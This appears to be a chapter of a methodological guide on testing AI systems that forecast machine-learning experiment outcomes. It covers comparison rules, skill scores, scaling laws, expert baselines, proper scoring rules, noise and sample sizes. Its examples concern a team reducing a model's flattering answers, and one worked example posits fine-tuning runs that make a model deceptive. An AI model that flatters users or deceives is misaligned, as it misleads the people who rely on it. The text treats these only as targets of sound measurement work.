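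AI agents write many near-duplicate programs. In the data for *MLE-World*, removing repeats that differed at most in comments and layout reduced 757,186 runs to 602,741. The researchers also looked for programs that matched once all variable names were replaced with placeholders, or that shared at least 90% of their short code fragments. They drew test programs only from those with no detected match. They acknowledge that two programs could still do the same thing in different code.

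In their test across environments, Wang and colleagues grouped near-duplicates and removed each test question's whole group from the records. They don't describe doing this for the tests within environments, so near-copies may explain part of the rise from 0.506 to 0.774. Opus 5 did better than the nearest-neighbour rule in all five environments, but near-copies may still have helped it, because a language model may recognise a copy that the rule misses. A tester can avoid this problem by grouping the experiments first and keeping each group entirely in the records or entirely in the test. Publishing the score of a rule that copies the nearest record would also help readers see how much copying could achieve.

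The records also move the forecaster's knowledge cut-off. If a model's training data ends in January but its prompt includes results from June, its cut-off is June, and a dated hold-out has to start after that. For a sealed forecast, the team should save the records along with the prompt, because different records can change the model's forecasts.

A prepared system has many settings, such as which records to include and how long to train, and the tester must choose them before scoring. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 100 yes/no questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 60%. Each score would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 69% on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the best score would usually be inflated less, but the team couldn't tell how much of it was luck. The team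 should choose the settings on a separate set of questions. Wang and colleagues did this by using only the records to choose the settings for their two statistical rules.

Finally, skill learned in one environment may not carry over to another. The fine-tuned model in *MLE-World* matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs in competitions it had trained on, but for only 53.3% in three competitions it had not trained on. DeepSeek scored 42.1% on those three, about the same as in the other competitions, so the fine-tuned model's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 37 points to 11. Because DeepSeek's score held steady, harder programs are unlikely to explain the fine-tuned model's drop.

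The same caution applies to the proposer trained with GPT-6 Sol's forecasts. Most of its test tasks differed from its training tasks only in model size or amount of training. In a stricter test, the researchers left the whole Qwen3 family out of the training and the records. The trained proposer still achieved a much larger average gain on Qwen3 than GPT-6 Sol with records (53.7 against 21.6), but it did better in only 62.5% of situations.

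In their tests across environments, Wang and colleagues used only small language models in pretraining, scored on the same ten tasks. They didn't test whether pretraining records help forecast the effects of later training, where most methods for reducing flattery would apply. A team that prepares a forecaster on one model's fine-tuning log should therefore test it on a second model before using it there.

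## Comparing the forecaster with experts and simple rules

A team with a log of past experiments can make forecasts from it without a language model. If a language model does no better than a simple rule applied to the log, the team gains nothing by asking it, however high its accuracy sounds. A tester should therefore score several rules on the same questions. The team with the flattering model could use these:

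| Rule | Forecast for a new method | Hard to beat when |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The rate of flattering answers stays the same | Most changes do little |
| Base rate | The share of past methods that worked | Nearly all methods work, or nearly none do |
| Mean of similar studies | The average change from methods of the same kind | Methods of one kind have similar effects |
| Nearest past case | The change from the most similar method | The log contains close variants |

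### The skill score

The *skill score* puts the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / rule's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that only matches the rule has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the rule has a negative skill. In the earlier example with methods A to E, the forecaster's Brier score was 0.102, and the rule of always forecasting the base rate of 0.4 scored 0.24. The forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.102/0.24 = 0.575, which means its Brier score was 57.5% lower than the rule's.

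That base rate came from the results of the same five methods, which the team didn't have when it made the forecasts. Suppose the base rate came instead from the team's older log, in which 70% of the methods had worked. Always forecasting f for an outcome that occurs in a share b of cases gives a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (f − b)². With b = 0.4 and f = 0.7, this is 0.33, and the skill of the same forecasts rises to 0.69. A tester can make a forecaster look better by choosing an outdated base rate, so it is best to report the skill against both base rates.

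A plain Brier score can be misleading when the base rate is low. The base rate in Chen and colleagues' main test set is about 22%, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. A forecaster that scored 0.16 would look good compared with the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but its skill score relative to the base rate would be only 0.07.

For effect forecasts, the same formula works with mean squared error in place of the Brier score. Vivalt compared forecasts of economic trials with two rules: predicting no effect and predicting the mean effect in the other papers. The errors below are Vivalt's, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, and the skill scores are calculated from them.

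| Results first public in 2026, from | Papers | GPT-5.5 | No effect | Mean of other papers | Skill against no effect | Skill against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 | 0.0323 | 0.0856 | 0.0745 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| February | 32 | 0.0328 | 0.0541 | 0.0465 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| May | 21 | 0.0233 | 0.0400 | 0.0348 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Each row includes the papers in the rows below it, so the January and February rows differ by only four papers. Those four had unusually large effects, which GPT-5.5 forecast well. Without them, its error hardly changes, but its skill against the mean falls by half. A skill score therefore depends on the test cases as well as the forecaster, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

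Random variation in the results also lowers the skill score, because it adds the same amount to both errors. For 19 of the papers from May onwards, Vivalt could estimate how much of the error came from sampling. Subtracting this sampling error raises GPT-6 Astra's skill against the mean on these papers from 0.43 to 0.55.

The mean of the other papers mixes very different interventions. To use more similar studies, Vivalt also grouped older ones into 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study from the others in its group gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's 0.021 on the new studies. But the older studies differ from the new ones, so the ratio of these errors isn't a skill score.

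### Rules with the same information

If the simple rule used for comparison is too weak, almost any forecaster will look skilled. Zhao and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, and measured their skill against a rule that repeats the last observed value, a comparison also used in weather forecasting. For each run, they divided the forecaster's mean absolute error by the rule's. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios, so that halving the rule's error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out, and subtracted the result from 1.

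A training loss nearly always keeps falling, so repeating the last value is an easy rule to beat. Measured against that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 on loss curves. Most of this apparent skill requires no knowledge of machine learning, because LC-PFN, a small network that extends curves without reading anything about the experiment, had a skill of 0.62. Measured against LC-PFN instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's skill is about 1 − 0.34/0.38 = 0.11.

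Language models led more clearly on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 on these curves, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reached 0.13. About a third of that lead came from reading the description and code.

The rule should also have the same past cases as the forecaster. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs, its error fell by 39%. But FT-PFN, another curve-fitting network, did about as well when given the same three runs and their settings, with a skill of 0.82 against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simply transferring the shape of the three curves to the new run gave a skill of 0.60.

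A rule based only on the learning curve cannot account for a change that takes effect later. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze some of the weights after the observed part of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs of runs that differed only in this change. Picking the run that was ahead when the forecast was made was right in 46% of the pairs. But all the pairs test the same code change with different random seeds and settings, so the result is strong evidence about that change and only weak evidence about code changes in general.

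### Extrapolating from small training runs

One demanding baseline for the forecaster is a rule that developers of large models already use. They train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the large model.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted L(C) = aCᵇ + c to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, where L is the final loss, C is the compute, and c is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and describes the prediction as highly accurate. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a programming test. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) points out that the report doesn't explain in detail how OpenAI made the HumanEval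 predictions.

Newer studies report exact errors. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project preregistered a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, using 300 times less compute than training the model took. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle collisions and then trained five more models. Their forecasts for those five were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

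Expressing a forecast's error as a percentage of the loss makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the largest small run ends at a loss of 2.40 and the large run at 2.25. Someone who predicted 2.40 for the large run would be off by only 6.7%. A forecast within 0.2% would be far better, since it would miss by at most 0.0045 when the loss fell by 0.15. But an error of 0.66% would be about 0.015, which could easily hide the difference between two good training methods.

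These forecasts also concern what happens when developers apply one recipe at a larger scale. Forecasting the effect of an intervention requires comparing a scaling law for the old recipe with one for the new. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how much work that takes. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, after searching at random for good training settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 settings per model size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

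Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tests a new method on a small model using only one or two settings may therefore reject the method because of a badly chosen learning rate.

Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far beyond its data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the estimates of c varied widely. They also compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. At the sizes they tested, placing the layers before each main block ("pre-norm") worked better than placing them after it ("post-norm"), as the field had already concluded. For much larger models, post-norm is forecast to eventually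 do better if each design can have its own c, but pre-norm stays ahead if both are assumed to have the same one.

They judged the designs by loss because models with the same pretraining data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities. This doesn't hold when the pretraining data changes, so they limited their method to changes in the model itself.

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues), however, found that a simple law accurately describes benchmark accuracy if the ratio of training text to model size stays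 fixed. Both findings can be true, since fixing that ratio rules out some of the changes that disturb the trend.

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found that compute predicts overall performance moderately well. Its forecasts for individual tasks were less accurate but still better than always predicting each task's average score.

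Small runs can also score at chance on a hard benchmark, so their accuracy can't be extrapolated. For Marin, this was a problem in runs with less than about 1% of the largest run's compute. The project therefore extrapolates a smoother measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, then uses results from other models to convert it into accuracy.

The team with the flattering model has no established law to use, because its methods change the fine-tuning data and the outcome it measures is a behaviour. It could still try each method on a smaller model and predict the same change in the large one. Where such a trial is practical, the forecaster should also have to beat this rule.

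### Designing an expert baseline

A claim that an AI forecaster did better than experts means little unless the tester says who the experts were and how they worked. For a test on flattery, the experts could be any machine learning researchers, people who have fine-tuned models against flattery, or people with a good record of forecasting such experiments. A tester who selects experts by their forecasting record has to choose them before they answer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with forecasters whom the forecasting site Metaculus paid because they had done well in its earlier tournaments.

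Those forecasters answered only 47% of the questions in Lu's main set. Skipped questions can distort a comparison. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and both sides score 0.10 on the easy ones and 0.25 on the hard ones. If the experts answer only the easy questions and the model answers all of them, the experts score 0.10 and the model scores 0.175, although neither is better. The tester should compare the two sides only on questions that both answered.

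A baseline taken from studies that used other questions is even less reliable. Lu reports a Brier score of 0.135 for o3 and cites two earlier studies in which human crowds scored 0.149 and 0.121. The model did better than the first crowd and worse than the second, but Lu acknowledges that the sets of questions differ in difficulty.

More time and access to papers should help people, particularly on unfamiliar methods. In Wen and colleagues' study, 25 experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, while those in *TasteVal* studied the literature for 4 to 16 hours before designing their experiments. Nine-minute judgments are a fair baseline for a team that would otherwise ask a colleague for a quick opinion, but beating them doesn't show that a model forecasts better than experts in the field can. If the model can search papers, the experts need the same search and date limit. They should also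 report any result they have already heard about.

People get tired, so it is sensible to give them fewer questions than models, as long as the two groups' scores are compared on the same questions. On ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about world events, models answered 1,000 questions within 24 hours, while people got a sample of 200, according to slides by the ForecastBench Team (2025).

A flat fee gives experts little reason to think for longer. Paying for each answer according to its Brier score rewards both effort and honest probabilities. A single prize for the best score works less well because cautious forecasters rarely win, which gives experts a reason to exaggerate their probabilities. Testers can measure how much pay or time matters by randomly assigning experts to different conditions.

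A model that states probabilities can beat experts just because the experts were only allowed to answer "yes" or "no". If an expert is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the tester records the answers as 1 and 0, the expert's Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With the same knowledge, the expert would score 0.21 by giving the chosen answer a probability of 0.7 each time.

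**Averaging.** Suppose five experts give method A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 of working, and it works. Their squared errors average 0.20, but their mean forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. The 0.04 difference is the variance of the five forecasts, and it would be the same if the method had failed. Under squared error, the mean forecast therefore always scores better than the experts do on average, as long as they disagree.

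The result of a comparison can depend on whether each side's forecasts are combined. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports results from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. A reader of the institute's post objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group. Averaging repeated answers from one model wouldn't fully answer the objection, because the answers are too similar. When Vivalt asked the same models the same questions again, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.97. Averaging forecasts from different models would be a closer match to a group of people.

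Choosing the best expert after the answers are scored tends to overstate that expert's accuracy. Suppose five experts each have a true accuracy of 60% and answer 45 questions. The best score will average about 68% through luck alone, so a model with a true accuracy of 65% would probably seem worse than the best expert. With 450 questions, the best score would average about 63%.

Picking the best expert by score inflates that expert's accuracy, especially when the tester picks a new one for each small topic. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them gets 69% right on average, more than the 60% that Wen and colleagues' best experts reached with an average of nine pairs per topic. A tester can avoid this inflation by picking the best expert using half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

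### How well people predict research results

Much of the research on people's forecasts of experiments comes from social science. Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Camerer and colleagues (2016, 2018) used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price serves as the group's estimated probability of success. The Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of study results before they are known, and DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined 100 projects from it. According to Vivalt, this line of research shows that human forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors.

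The two designs test different skills. A trader in a replication market can read the original paper and see how large the effect was and how many people took part. Someone forecasting the effect of a new intervention has no earlier result to consult, so a good record in replication markets would be weak evidence of that person's skill at this task. The platform's questions are closer to those an alignment team would ask.

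In the machine learning studies so far, Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than guessing, and the doctoral students in Park and colleagues' small pilot did only slightly better than always forecasting the average. Neither study did much to test how well people could forecast with more preparation. Vivalt compared language models' economic forecasts with simple rules but not with people, so good results there don't show that the models predict trials better than economists do.

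### Language models and top forecasters on world events

Language models have come much closer to the best human forecasters on world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems are built around language models, with tools for searching the news and combining several forecasts. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

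The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Since then, it has used a statistical adjustment to compare people and models that answered different questions, and it acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark and has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

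The simple rule of copying the market price also does very well on ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026. None beat the price after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, and 442 did worse. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than using the price well.

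People do better in other comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects results from Metaculus, where a team of professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Those bots are now old, but Metaculus's more recent leaderboard also ranks the professionals above individual bots.

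Even if an AI forecaster were clearly superior on world events, that would be weak evidence about how well it forecasts experiments. Many questions about world events come with a market price, a long series of past values, or daily news. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' view that the many data-heavy questions favour AI. A new fine-tuning method usually has no market price, and its past results may be only a few runs in a private log.

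A model that forecasts one kind of training run well may not do so even for another kind. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for the highest skill on fine-tuning losses, at 0.65. Gemini's skill on reinforcement learning rewards was −0.15, meaning that its forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value.

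## Scoring the forecasts and deciding how many are needed

Comparing AI forecasts with those from experts or simple rules can mislead even when all the forecasts cover the same questions. The scoring rule may reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe, or the test may have too few questions to separate skill from luck. The worked examples and recalculations below are original unless credited to a source.

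### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that method A will work with probability q, but states the probability p. Its Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the method works and p² if it doesn't. Judged by its own belief, the forecaster should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term doesn't depend on the stated probability p. The second is zero when p equals the believed probability q and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, an expert who is right 70% of the time scores better on average by stating 0.7 than by claiming certainty.

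Some natural alternatives lack this property. One is to average the absolute distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared distance. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.7 probability then expects an average distance of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it gets a better score by claiming to be certain.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. The expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and that again means p = q. The two rules treat confident errors very differently:

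| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare failures. Suppose 5% of fine-tuning runs make a model deceptive, and a forecaster always puts the risk at 0.1% instead of 5%. Understating the risk fifty-fold worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.0499, but worsens the expected logarithmic score from 0.20 to 0.35.

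A single wrong answer of 0% or 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other answers were. A tester can avoid this by treating every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%, and should announce these limits beforehand. But forecasters then gain nothing by distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The Brier score is the safer main measure for most tests, and the logarithmic score is worth adding if the purpose of the test is to study rare failures.

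### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score for different reasons. To see the reasons, the tester groups together all cases with the same stated probability and compares each group with what happened. Suppose a forecaster gave one of three probabilities to each of 50 methods, and 20 of the methods worked:

| Stated probability | Methods | Worked | Observed frequency | Calibration term | Resolution term |
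|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.072 |

- The *calibration term* is the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the group's share of the cases. For the last group it is (20/50) × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.016.
- The *resolution term* is the squared gap between the group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, weighted in the same way. For the last group it is (20/50) × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.036.
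- The *uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score for always forecasting the base rate.

The Brier score equals calibration − resolution + uncertainty, which here is 0.018 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.186. Averaging the 50 squared errors gives the same figure.

The forecaster is overconfident in its highest forecasts, because only 70% of the methods it gave a 90% chance of working did work. A team could correct this by reading 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.5 as 0.4, which would remove the calibration term and lower the score to 0.168. Relabelling forecasts in this way cannot improve the resolution, because the forecaster would have to separate good methods from bad ones more cleanly.

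Small groups exaggerate the calibration term. Even if each of the 50 methods had worked with exactly the stated probability, luck would have produced an average calibration term of about 0.009, half the value in the table. Forecasters also tend to use many different probabilities, so testers have to group nearby values, and the three parts then add up only approximately.

### Noise in the outcome

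Chance variation in the results leaves even a perfect forecaster with some error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points from using one particular set of 1,000 test items. The researchers also repeated the training recipe, changing only the random seed, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the data. The variation between these runs was roughly twice as large.

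Such noise limits how well any forecast can score on yes/no questions. Suppose method A truly lowers the rate of flattering answers by 6 points, and the question is whether the measured drop will be at least 5. The measurement has a standard error of 2 points, so it typically misses the true value by about that much. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measured drop will reach 5 points about 69% of the time. The best possible forecast is therefore 69%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

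Averaging four training runs would halve the standard error if all the noise comes from differences between runs. The answer would then be "yes" 84% of the time, and the best expected score would improve to 0.13. Collecting more answers to each prompt also helps, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited answers would reduce the variance by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

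When several runs of similar experiments exist, a tester can estimate how much of the outcome anyone could predict. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, did this for two small language models that various groups had trained further to solve maths problems. Duan measured how much each of 18 training runs improved the model on individual problems that it had rarely solved before. Duan then repeatedly split the runs into halves and correlated the halves' average gains to estimate the reliability R, the share of variation in the average gains that the runs have in common. A forecast made beforehand should not be expected to have a correlation with the average gains higher than √R, which Duan calls the noise ceiling. This ceiling was about 0.9 for both models.

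A forecast with correlation r therefore captures r²/R of the predictable variation. For one of the models, the best signal available before training had a correlation of 0.52 with the average gains, where the ceiling was 0.95, so it captured 0.52²/0.95², or 30%, of the predictable variation. The same kinds of signal captured more than half of the predictable variation in the models' final accuracy, because a model that starts out better at a problem also tends to end up better at it. To test whether a forecaster can predict an intervention's effect, a tester should score the predicted change rather than the predicted final score.

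The ceiling is much lower for a single run. Only 28% of the variation in one run's gains was common to all runs of the first model, and 36% to all runs of the second. A forecaster that knew only this common part, and knew it perfectly, would have a correlation with a new run's gains of at most √0.28 = 0.53 for the first model and √0.36 = 0.60 for the second. But the runs used different data and training methods, so a forecaster given those details might predict some of the remaining variation.

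**Subtracting the noise.** For effect forecasts, a tester can remove the average contribution of noise from the error. Let f be the forecast, τ the true effect and t = τ + e the measured effect, where e averages zero and is unrelated to the forecast. Then

average of (f − t)² = (f − τ)² + SE²

where SE is the standard error of the measurement. Subtracting SE² leaves an estimate of the error relative to the true effect. Vivalt does this for 538 questions from 19 economics papers, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145. Sampling noise therefore accounted for 39% of the model's apparent error.

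Subtracting the squared standard error works only on average. If a forecaster predicts a drop of 6 points, the team measures 5, and the standard error is 2, the corrected squared error is 1 − 4 = −3, which is meaningless for a single question. The standard error must also include every source of random variation. If it is based only on the number of test items, it leaves out the variation between training runs, and the tester subtracts too little. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so nobody can estimate this variation from their main dataset. A tester should repeat at least a sample of the experiments.

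### Confidence intervals for published results

A score on a few dozen questions can differ a lot from the forecaster's true accuracy. A 95% confidence interval shows by how much. Testers construct it so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For small tests, the Wilson interval works better than simply adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. With a measured accuracy p on n questions and z = 1.96, it runs between

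[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies this to the accuracies that Wen and colleagues published, treating the pairs as independent:

| Forecaster and questions | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System, unpublished pairs | 21 of 33 | 47% to 78% |
| System, pairs also given to experts | 29 of 45 | 50% to 77% |
| Experts' majority vote, same pairs | 22 of 45 | 35% to 63% |
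| System, all published test pairs | 77.0% of 1,585 | 75% to 79% |

The interval for the unpublished pairs includes both 50% and 77%, so that test was too small to show whether the system had any skill on unpublished ideas, or whether it did worse on them than on published ones.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

The intervals for the system and the experts overlap, but overlap is a crude test when both answered the same 45 pairs. Only the pairs that exactly one of them got right are evidence of which is better.

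Let b be the number of pairs that only the system got right and c the number that only the experts got right. Since the totals were 29 and 22, b − c must be 7. If neither side were better, each of these b + c pairs would be equally likely to favour either side. In the exact form of McNemar's test, the p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least this uneven in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

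| Only system right (b) | Only experts right (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

All five rows fit the published totals. The difference between the system and the experts is significant only if at most nine of the 45 pairs had exactly one side right. If the system's successes were unrelated to the experts', we would expect about 23 such pairs, as in the fourth row. Wen and colleagues don't report how many there were. The experts' majority was right about half the time, so there is little reason to expect that the system matched it on 36 pairs or more. This comparison therefore gives weak support to the claim that the system beats experts "by a large margin."

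Anyone with the individual answers could settle this in minutes, which is a good reason for testers to publish them. For Brier scores or effect forecasts, the equivalent check takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question and computes a confidence interval for the average difference. Miller recommends this paired approach whenever two models answer the same questions. It needs no extra data, and it gives a narrower interval if both forecasters tend to score poorly on the same questions.

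### How many questions a test needs

A tester can work out the necessary number of questions in advance by choosing the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance that the test will show a significant difference if the real one is that large. To distinguish a true accuracy of a from guessing at 50%, the number of independent questions is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

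For a = 0.6, this is [(0.98 + 0.41)/0.1]², or about 194 questions.

| True accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the gap between a forecaster's true accuracy and chance roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. With only 33 pairs, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of a significant result.

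Telling two good forecasters apart takes more questions. Miller gives the number needed as n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the question-by-question differences in score. For right-or-wrong answers, V = d − δ², where d is the share of questions on which exactly one forecaster is right. If d is 40%, a test needs about 1,250 questions to detect a difference of 5 points and about 310 to detect a difference of 10. If the true gap between Wen and colleagues' system and their experts is 16 points, and d is about one half, around 160 pairs would be enough to detect it.

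Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969. The example mistakenly sets V to 1/9. Its stated assumptions (two scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. The advice is still reasonable because V is often larger for right-or-wrong answers.

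Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. To estimate to within 5 percentage points how often a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true, a tester needs about 246 of them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates the statistical power of a planned test and can account for questions that are hard for both models.

### Questions that share a paper, dataset or model

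All of these numbers assume independent questions. Ten questions about fine-tuning on the same dataset are not independent, because a forecaster that misjudges the dataset will probably get most of them wrong. If the questions come in groups of m and the forecaster's scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

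Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Suppose a team asks 200 questions, ten about each of 20 datasets, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test is as informative as about 54 independent questions. To match 194 independent questions, the team would need about 720 questions on 72 datasets. It would do better to ask fewer questions about each dataset and use more datasets.

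A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for closely related questions. Miller reports that, on a maths test with 250 problems in ten languages each, treating the versions of a problem as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

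Standard errors that ignore such problems seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To account for related questions, the paper resamples whole groups of them. The tester draws groups at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times to see how much the score varies.

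Tests of machine learning forecasts have many such groups. Chen and colleagues use 426 test questions, each combining one of five models, one of 16 failure modes and a dataset. One dataset can supply at most 5 × 16 = 80 questions, so the test covers at least six datasets. If it covers only six, with about 71 questions each, even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 8, making the 426 questions equivalent to about 53 independent ones. They found that the dataset influences the outcome more than the model or the failure mode does. Errors on questions that share a dataset are therefore likely to be correlated, although a forecaster that understands the datasets well might still make mostly unrelated errors.

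How the tester groups the questions also determines what the interval covers. Bansal and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling ideas and keeping the same eight tasks. Those intervals show how much the results might change with other ideas for the same tasks, but not how well the models would forecast on a new task. The forecasting test in *TasteVal* keeps its four tasks fixed too. The benchmark's main comparison with experts also resamples the tasks, and the researchers found that differences between tasks caused most of the uncertainty.

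Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, however many questions came from it. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error is 0.021 with this weighting and 0.016 if every question counts equally. The paper-weighted error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out, so no single paper accounts for the result.

### When no failures have occurred

A forecaster with a perfect record on a small test could still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, this rate is close to 3/n.

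Suppose a forecaster has declared 60 fine-tuning datasets harmless and none of them has caused a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate among datasets it clears could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. If the 60 were really 12 datasets in five nearly identical versions each, the effective sample size would be closer to 12 and the limit would be about 22% (the rule gives 25%, which is slightly too high for such a small sample).

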